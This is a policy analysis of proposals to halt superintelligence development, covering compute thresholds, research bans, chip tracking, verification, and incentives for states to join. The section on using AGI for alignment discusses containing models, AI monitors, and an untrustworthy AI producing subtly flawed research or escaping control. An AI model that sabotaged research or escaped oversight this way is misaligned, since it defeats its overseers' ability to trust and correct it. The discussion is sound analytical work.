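Scher and colleagues worry about sudden leaps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, in which case limits on training size would do little to restrict it. In a discussion attached to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant replies that sudden improvements that work with little computing power have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring for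 a treaty meant to last ten years, but such an improvement becomes more likely over several decades.

One objection is that such a ban restricts scientific freedom. A mathematician could break the law by publishing a paper, without ever training a model. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea," but reply that this ban could be narrow, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

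The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy law violates freedom of speech. AI knowledge is also already spread across private companies, so a ban could slow new discoveries but not erase existing knowledge.

Secrecy might also make AI less safe. When a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement called for criminal penalties for sharing advanced AI research, one of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to tighter restrictions if governments found a way to reduce those harms. One compromise would be to let inspectors and licensed safety researchers read restricted work that they could not publish. They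 could check a company's claims without revealing its methods to everyone else, although the public would have to trust their conclusions.

### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. A legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

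The same progress would bring a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today below the monitoring threshold after about four years and two months. A developer could then train it without telling anyone. After five years, training it would take only 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the sixteen H100s that now need two years to train it would finish in three days.

Faster progress would make the problem much worse. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent growth of "effective compute" at about tenfold a year. That figure includes larger training runs as well as better methods, so it is an upper bound on how fast methods alone have improved. If methods did improve tenfold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run five years from now would match a 10²⁹ FLOP run today, which uses 100,000 times as much compute.

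The same analysis gives a rough idea of when legal training might become dangerous. It assumes that an AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. That gain would reduce the compute needed to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take a little over eight years. The 10²⁸ and 10,000 figures are both uncertain, but the result suggests that a fixed threshold could fail within a decade.

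This is the best argument for restricting research. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement expects that overworked regulators could at most halve the rate at which methods improve. That would extend the eight years to nearly 17. For today's 10²⁴ FLOP models to stay above the monitoring threshold for 30 years, methods could improve by only about 17 percent a year. A halt lasting decades would therefore need a research ban far more effective than that reader thinks possible.

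### How governments could revise it

Regulators could also lower the threshold as methods improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and 30-day rule but a different voting rule. A majority of a 15-member council could make the change permanent. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected. No single country could block a necessary change, but the United States and China may be reluctant to join a body that could outvote them on something so important.

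The treaty could also lower its thresholds automatically, dividing them by three every year unless both governments agreed to a different figure. A deadlock would then make the rules stricter instead of weaker. Inspectors could adjust the rate based on what they learned from monitoring medium-sized runs.

Automatic reductions in the monitoring threshold would eventually affect ordinary users. After five years, the threshold would fall from 10²² to 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about 43 minutes. Inspectors could not supervise every run of that size. If AI methods kept improving, even consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the threshold could keep a ban working for some extra years, but a much longer ban would depend on slowing the research that improves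 these methods.

At a threefold rate, the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about as permissive as MIRI's would be after two years without revision.

### How long the ban should last

Scher and colleagues would accept a halt of decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Since nobody knows how hard the technical problem is, they would prepare for a long halt and let governments shorten it later. Even if the problem turned out to be easy, governments would still need time to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

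Plan A's target date of 2040, about ten years after the agreement takes effect, is flexible, because according to Rodriguez and Cox the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for not planning on a much longer wait:

1. Agreements collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
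2. Covert projects advance. A government that had hidden some of its chips could keep working towards a superintelligence of its own, and might succeed after somewhat more than a decade.
3. Training gets cheaper. Once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous model, no government could be confident that others were keeping the agreement.

International limits on a dangerous technology can last for decades. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those failures. A ban on superintelligence would have to last as long as the treaty has and work better, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

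The second reason is weaker by the plan's own estimate, since the AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its scenario a less than 10 percent chance of success. The third depends partly on what the treaty allows. Plan A would publish new training methods, letting everyone, including hidden projects, train powerful models more cheaply. MIRI's research ban would slow that down. The deadline that Plan A's supporters describe would therefore come sooner partly because of their own plan.

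Several readers of the AI Futures Project announcement proposed ways to extend the deadline. One reader suggested dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Countries might then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading models again, which would give diplomats time to revive a failed treaty. One of Plan A's authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Another reader suggested letting research continue but severely restricting the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

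Kokotajlo warns that if a long slowdown allowed more chips and the agreement then failed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. He would have the parties destroy the data centers built since the agreement began.

Waiting also carries risks unrelated to cheating. Astral Codex Ten points out that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. As researchers made AI safer, the danger of building it would fall while those other dangers continued, and at some point further delay would do more harm than good. The blog estimates that this would take decades, not centuries.

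### Conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, though they leave the details open. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, should have a multi-year record of solving its problems. Experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should have strong protections against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and an internationally monitored project should build the superintelligence. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the balance of power.

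Expert agreement would be the hardest condition to judge. A record of success with weaker systems is useful evidence, but a superintelligence might behave differently once it could escape human control. The conditions also do not specify which experts must agree or how many. If the companies that wanted to build superintelligence chose the experts, they could probably get the answer they wanted. A treaty should name an independent panel in advance and require it to publish its reasons, including any dissents.

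The final decision would be political. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to approve any lasting increase in the training threshold, so the ban would continue until both were satisfied. That is a good default if the main danger is building superintelligence too early. But the veto could also let either government prolong the ban to hold back the other, long after most scientists thought it safe to proceed.

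Plan A would lift its restrictions in two steps, according to Astral Codex Ten. Once people were very certain that human-level AI systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give those systems final control over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders would still make everyday policy. Superintelligence would come later because it requires stronger proof of safety. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100, people should wait.

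That would make AI systems the main judges of whether it was safe to build their successors. They might understand the question better than any human panel. But if people had been wrong to trust them in the first step, nobody would be well placed to correct the mistake in the second. Governments could reduce this risk by still requiring separate human approval for superintelligence and by postponing the transfer of any power they could not take back.

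### Whether to use AGI to solve alignment

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans worked on alignment. He thinks that a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve it in a few years. Plan A would try to get there in stages:

1. Companies keep the expert-level AI in data centers whose connections to the outside are so slow that copying out the weights would take decades.
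2. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build deliberately untrustworthy models, under strict controls, to learn how they behave.
3. People use whatever reliable work they can get from these systems to make the next ones more trustworthy.
4. Once they trust the systems to do honest research, they put enormous numbers of them to work on aligning a superintelligence.

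Scher and colleagues think this could work if companies were much more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They have doubts about early AGI, and they point out that a more advanced system would be more likely to solve the problem but also more dangerous if it had the wrong goals. The plan needs a system that is capable enough to help but weak enough to contain, and nobody knows whether such a system exists.

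The third stage is probably the weakest. Guards and slow connections may keep an AI from escaping, but they can't make it do good research. An untrustworthy system could produce work that looks convincing but contains a subtle flaw. People could check some of its results, such as a mathematical proof or a tool that detects lies planted by the researchers. A claim about how a superintelligence will behave would be much harder to check, because they could not safely test it.

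Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt his Plan A, and compares the risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so if his estimate is right, Plan A is probably too risky by their standard. But a complete halt carries risks too, and they give no comparable estimate of the chance that it would collapse before researchers had finished, so nobody can say which plan is safer.

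Starting with a halt and building a guarded AGI later would be easier than doing the reverse. Once such a system existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Waiting would also give researchers time to test the guards on weaker models. But each year of waiting would leave less time before the treaty ended. Governments that expected an agreement to last 50 years could leave the problem to human researchers for a long time. If they expected it to last ten, they would have to start building the guarded AGI almost at once or accept that the race might resume with the problem unsolved.

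## How cheating would be detected

Neither the MIRI agreement nor Plan A would last long if each government had to trust the other to comply. Inspectors would mostly track chips, because only a few factories can make them and a large AI project needs many. They would count the chips already sold, follow new ones from the factory, gather both in declared data centers, and check how they were being used. They would also have to search for undeclared sites. Governments could start counting chips now, but the equipment for checking what chips are doing has not advanced beyond small pilots.

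### Counting the chips already sold

Plan A's inspectors would begin with the largest data centers, which can be the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan. Plan A estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

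Nobody has carried out such a count. *Additional research for Plan A* instead estimates how much computing power China could hide if it competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal. As quoted by a reader of the post, the estimate is that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence, with 80 percent confidence. If China hid 1.4 percent, 98.6 percent would remain, which is close to the 98.5 percent figure. According to the same post, members of the team had different intuitions and the team is still very uncertain.

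Astral Codex Ten applies the missing 1.5 percent to China's chips, but the passage that the reader quotes refers to the world's chips. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's total would mean hiding almost 16 percent of China's.

Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. One method added up the cases in indictments and news reports, then allowed for undiscovered ones. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by their likely sales. Together they gave a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.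 The gap between the low and high figures is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total computing power.

Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks investigators may have detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. Trade records alone would miss most cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. A single American indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth.

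If Beijing wanted the deal, it could find and declare many of the chips smuggled into China. But American inspectors could not check that declaration against Nvidia's sales records, and there is no agreed total to use instead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the question in its title is unanswered. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, while Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates for China may be compatible, since many of its chips are weaker than an H100. Still, a claim to have found 98.5 percent of the chips would be hard to defend without a more reliable total.

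### Following new chips to declared sites

New chips are much easier to track. Nvidia and Huawei design many of the best ones, and a handful of manufacturers, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, can produce them. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and would station auditors in the factories. Export controls already work somewhat like this, so governments could begin quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that the three companies that dominate chip-design software could also help by refusing to serve forbidden projects.

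Chips are more likely to disappear after they leave the factory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking that chips are where their owners declared them.

Engineers have proposed chips that could help prove their location. A chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the server would time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond would put the chip no more than 150 kilometers from the server. The method would not work for older chips that lack the necessary secret key, and a missing reply might only mean somebody had switched the chip off.

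Plan A calls its jointly audited data centers "whitesites." Auditors from the other country would check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of that equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. That is cheap compared with the data centers. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop, so a treaty signed now would have to rely on cruder checks at first.

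### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so knowing where they are isn't enough. Inspectors could look for outward signs, such as changes in electricity use or in the flow of data to a chip's memory. Cloud companies already use a similar approach to catch customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. A government with skilled engineers might be able to disguise a training run, however, so researchers are also working on a system that would check the calculations themselves:

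1. The owner declares every job that the data center runs.
2. Devices called network taps sit on the cables to the outside world. They compute a hash of everything that passes, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data.
3. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
4. Inspectors later pick jobs at random. The owner feeds the data for those jobs into a sealed group of computers, which repeats the work and reports whether it matches the declaration.

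*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the taps and hashes, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains the random checks. The inspectors do not have to repeat every job, because the owner cannot predict which ones they will choose. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

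Taps on the cables outside a data center could miss a training run whose results never left the building, because chips mostly exchange data with each other during training. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that outside taps would add less than 0.01 percent to the upfront cost of a data center. Inside, there is far more traffic to record, and he expects inspectors would have to introduce taps gradually and sample the data.

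Checks on running models are closer to ready than checks on training. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the designer recommends checking running models first and auditing newly trained ones after the fact until better methods exist. These audits might catch a forbidden model only after somebody had built it, which could be too late if the model were dangerous enough.

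Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two early projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing similar equipment on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes both the failures and the successes. Amodo has an interest in making the field look promising, but Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also reports that researchers mostly agree on what a minimum working system should include. Taps on outside cables seem achievable in one or two years. A system that could reliably detect training in a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips, against a government determined to fool it, may well take longer.

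### Searching for undeclared sites

Large data centers are difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph their construction and detect their heat, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one of several checks on a future agreement. The covert Chinese project in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That many actual H100s would use about 350 megawatts before cooling, enough to stand out on most power grids. However, newer chips would need less electricity for the same work, and China could divide them among many ordinary-looking buildings.

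Spies and informants would have to find what satellites missed. One of Plan A's authors, replying to readers of the AI Futures Project announcement, thought they would very likely discover a project of that size. Another participant put the chance at over 70 percent. Both are guesses, but a slow project would give intelligence agencies more time to find it. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 41 percent chance over five years and a 65 percent chance over ten.

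An AI treaty could copy a stronger tool from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one of these inspections. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong, so an AI treaty might work better if it scheduled some surprise inspections at random.

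### How long a covert project would need

Plan A calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. As a rough check, suppose China could complete a dangerous training run in 100 days on all of its chips. The same run on 1.5 percent of them would take 6,667 days, or about 18 years.

Training methods would probably improve during that time. If the same chips could do 50% more each year, the run would take about 5.2 years instead of 18.3. This follows from the formula (gᵀ − 1) / ln g = R, where R is the number of years the run would take without any improvement (18.3), g is the yearly improvement factor (1.5) and T is the number of years it actually takes.

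This assumes that the project uses all its chips for one run, that none of them break, that it can adopt better methods partway through, and that nobody finds it. Some of these assumptions favor the cheater. A project that couldn't switch methods during training would do best to wait almost five years and then train for two and a half. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement suggests that chips mostly wear out after about five years, which would slow a project that couldn't replace them.

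The result also depends on how many chips China has hidden and how fast methods improve. The table assumes that China has 9 percent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins.

| Hidden computing power | Share of China's total | No improvement | 50 percent better each year | Three times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of the world's | 1.1 percent | 25 years | 5.9 years | 3.0 years |
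| 1.5 percent of China's | 1.5 percent | 18 years | 5.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.25 percent of the world's | 2.8 percent | 10 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.4 percent of the world's | 15.6 percent | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

The 0.25 percent row matches the covert project in Plan A's story, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide. The last row uses the top of the paper's range, where the run takes less than two years even if methods do not improve.

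However, a covert project would have to do the research leading up to superintelligence, as well as train it. In Plan A's story, the pause begins about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, and one reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. One of the authors replied that companies would have been using about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many as the covert project.

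If research slows in proportion to computing power, the project, with 200 times fewer chips, would need 200 years to do one year's work using today's methods. It would need about 11 years if methods improved by 50% a year, which fits the paper's claim, or about five if they improved threefold a year. Researchers disagree about how much AI research depends on computing power. If having 200 times fewer chips made the work only 14 times slower, the project could finish in under five years even if methods improved by only 50% a year.

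"More than a decade" is therefore possible, but only if China hides few chips, methods improve slowly and research depends heavily on computing power. A government deciding whether to sign would be safer planning for about five years. Reducing the number of hidden chips could gain it time, but in most of these cases slowing the spread of better methods would help more.

A covert project would also have to get ahead of everyone else. One of Plan A's authors argues that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under the plan, because legal AI would keep improving, but could gain a great deal under a complete halt. A reader replied that Plan A would leave the world full of data centers and robots, which a secretly built AI could help its owners seize. Under a halt, the reader argued, there would be less to seize, and a country trying to build robots and weapons factories from scratch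 would attract attention.

### Checking a ban on research

MIRI's research ban would slow the spread of better methods, but it would be harder to check than a limit on training, since a researcher can have an idea without using a chip. Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce such a ban and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects.

Governments could start rewarding whistleblowers immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, along with anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. Asylum would be especially important for people in authoritarian countries, but it would help only those who could leave.

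Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. A representative of the researcher's own government might sit in to prevent misconduct. Scher would consider adding lie detectors, despite the lack of evidence that they are reliable, because even a weak signal might justify a closer look. But the tests could also cast suspicion on many innocent people. If 100 out of 10,000 researchers were cheating, and a test caught 80 percent of them but wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, it would flag 80 cheaters and 990 innocent people.

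Full-time auditors could work alongside the staff of known AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could help by checking the companies' code for forbidden methods, but the auditors would have to make sure that nobody had manipulated the programs or withheld code from them. Companies could also have five or more employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. This would be cheap, but Scher doubts that it would stop a highly competent cheater.

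Scher's most useful idea may be to review the code for large training runs on monitored chips. A small team might discover a better method in secret but would want a large data center to make full use of it. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they could stop the run and ask where it came from, even if they had missed the original experiment.

Scher considers secret data centers the most serious gap, because all the checks on chips depend on knowing where the chips are. Small experiments are another gap. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who wanted to confirm that an idea works at scale would need more chips, which would make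 them easier to detect.

The checks would also get weaker as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project that now needs hundreds of skilled people might later need only chips and a capable model. It would then have few employees who could report it or answer inspectors' questions. This is a good reason to start a research ban before AI can do most of the work. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and is unsure how easy the ban would be to verify.

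### Total research transparency

Plan A would open up research instead of banning most of it. Under its rule of "total research transparency," companies would publish everything except the weights and customer data, including training code, designs and test results. Outsiders could also run any experiment that a company's researchers could. Even the company's own researchers could not look at the weights directly.

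Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make rules much easier to enforce, as well as helping scientists spot dangers. Outside experts could see when a company was breaking the spirit of a rule, and rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to report it. Companies would also find it harder to train an AI to be secretly loyal to them before selling it to a government or army.

The current system is much slower. For a recent report on the risks at leading AI companies, METR sent each company a list of questions. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they did not want published. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. One employee who spent three weeks testing a company's safeguards from the inside could not tell his manager how the work was going.

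The main objection to publication is that a covert project could also read the research and use all its chips to apply it. If publication sped up improvement from 50 percent a year to threefold a year, the covert project in Plan A's scenario might need five years instead of 11. Published methods might also make existing open-weight models more dangerous.

Plan A responds that most progress should come from larger data centers, which a covert project cannot copy. It also expects companies to invest less in new methods once competitors can use them for free. That incentive might not be strong enough, because a company could still profit from being first. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, one Plan A author has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

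Keeping research secret would not fully solve the problem either. One participant pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about any breakthrough. These two governments are also the most capable of running a large covert project. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and smaller states, but the United States and China would have it unless the discovery itself were prevented.

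Publication is therefore reasonable for safety tests and for methods that help only companies with very large data centers, but unwise for anything that makes powerful AI much cheaper to train. Someone would have to review the research first to decide which is which, so even Plan A would probably need some confidential inspection. Planned Obsolescence predicts that, in practice, governments will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

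### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can check a data center can also steal its data, which might include trade secrets, customers' private messages or military plans. Governments could refuse to open their military data centers, but an exemption would give them an obvious place to hide a banned project. A full list of data centers would also show a rival what to attack in a war.

The hash system would solve part of this problem, because inspectors would see only the result of each check, in a format both sides had agreed on. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also explains how each side could avoid relying on the other's processors. The system would repeat calculations, compare the results and physically monitor the equipment, and both sides would have to trust only simple parts that they could inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without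 revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace some of these steps, but they are not yet practical for this purpose.

Automated checks would still produce false alarms. A person might then have to look at the data to find out what had happened, and a hostile government could raise alarms on purpose to see more of it. The treaty could limit this exposure by having a neutral team examine the data inside the sealed facility and tell the inspectors only whether it had found a violation.

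Checks on people are more open to abuse than checks on chips. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is small for whistleblower channels and large for software that records everything a researcher types. He suggests that searches of homes, files and computers require a warrant from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but a government running a covert project could delay the appointment. The treaty should therefore require each country to agree on its judges before receiving any benefits.

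## When a state gains by joining, and what it can be offered

Inspectors can check whether countries are keeping an agreement, but a government will join only if it thinks joining is better than racing to build superintelligent AI. Its choice depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be, how likely it is to win, and how far it trusts the other parties. Offers such as computing power or money matter most to governments that see joining and racing as about equally good. The United States and China began formal talks about AI risks in September 2026, but they have announced no plans for a ban.

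### Racing as a problem of trust

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first often assume that China would break any agreement. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and end up worse off than if they had kept the deal.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is the wrong model. They take two assumptions from the case for racing and ask what follows from them:

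1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

If both are true, racing invites an attack by rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues also warn, and losing control of the system could destroy the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

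Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other does. They illustrate this with a small table of payoffs, which fits their argument only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. Read that way, one state's payoffs are:

| | The other state cooperates | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
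| This state cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state could gain by changing its choice alone. Each state's best choice therefore depends on p, the chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should cooperate if p is more than one in nine. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, p would have to be more than one in two. The worse racing is compared with mutual cooperation, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

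The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence might value being its only owner at more than 10, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want security, not dominance, and they don't defend the assumption because they are addressing people who already hold it. Their argument answers those people well but is a less reliable guide to what governments will do.

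Even a government that wanted only to survive might race. In another of their examples, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, racing looks safer. An agreement would have to persuade them that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent.

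Inspections also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, see this as the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and no economy depends on it yet. Compliance with limits on AGI would be harder to inspect, since businesses and armies would probably be using similar systems in the same data centers.

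### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate when an offer could change a government's mind. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe, which it values at −500. If there is no catastrophe, it sees a 40 percent chance of winning, valued at 100, and a 60 percent chance of losing, valued at −60. Joining an agreement is worth 10, or −200 if another party cheats, which has a 5 percent chance of happening.

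- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60) − 0.2 × 500 = −96.8.
- Joining is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5.

This government should join without any further offer. But if it put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.5 percent, racing would be worth 0.995 × 4 − 0.005 × 500 = 1.48, and the government would race. Joining and racing are equally good when the chance is about 0.9 percent. The table starts from the 0.5 percent case and changes one number at a time.

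| Change | Value of racing | Value of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.48 | −0.5 | Race |
| Benefit of joining rises from 10 to 13 | 1.48 | 2.35 | Join |
| Racing carries a penalty of 3 | −1.52 | −0.5 | Join |
| Chance of being cheated falls from 5 to 4 percent | 1.48 | 1.6 | Join |
| Chance of winning rises from 40 to 60 percent | 33.32 | −0.5 | Race |
| Chance of winning falls from 40 to 20 percent | −30.36 | −0.5 | Join |

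A small benefit or slightly better inspections would be enough to persuade a government that is close to undecided. But a government with a 60 percent chance of winning the race would join only if membership were worth about 46. Offers are therefore unlikely to persuade the leader unless it also comes to see the race as more dangerous.

Supporters of a ban think no government would race if it understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes one exception for a leader who believed racing had a 95 percent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. With the values above, that gamble is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, and no plausible offer could match it. The website rejects those odds as unrealistic, but a leader who believed them would still act on them.

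The example also leaves out how one state's choice affects another's chances. If most states stopped, a state that kept racing would have fewer competitors and a better chance of finishing first, but more governments would be trying to stop it.

### What members could be offered

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters, so a university could use them without creating another site to watch. The countries with the most chips, mainly the United States and China, would pay. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million, not including buildings and electricity.

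That offer would appeal most to countries with good scientists but few chips. They might not trust it, though, because a cluster's owner can cut off a remote user at any time. In November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The treaty could promise each member a fixed amount of computing time and allow an owner to withdraw it only after an independent ruling.

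Finished AI services would be cheaper to provide, since running a model for one more customer costs far less than training it. AI companies could offer discounts, or richer governments could pay. Countries without an AI industry would gain most, but anyone can already download free models only a few months behind the best. The services would therefore be more valuable if the agreement stopped companies from publishing stronger models. They would also make members dependent on suppliers, because a government that used a foreign model in its hospitals or tax office would struggle to run them if the supplier withdrew it.

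Plan A would offer other states data centers on their own territory, according to Astral Codex Ten. A data center is harder to switch off from abroad when it is inside the country that uses it. Technology companies could pay for construction in return for the income, while the host supplied land and power. Countries with cheap electricity would be the most likely to accept.

The offer is risky because a host that left the agreement could seize the chips. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its clusters, but a state that left so that it could race would have a strong reason to refuse. Until Trump changes his policy, other governments also have little reason to believe an American promise of data centers. He said on November 20 that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi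 and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

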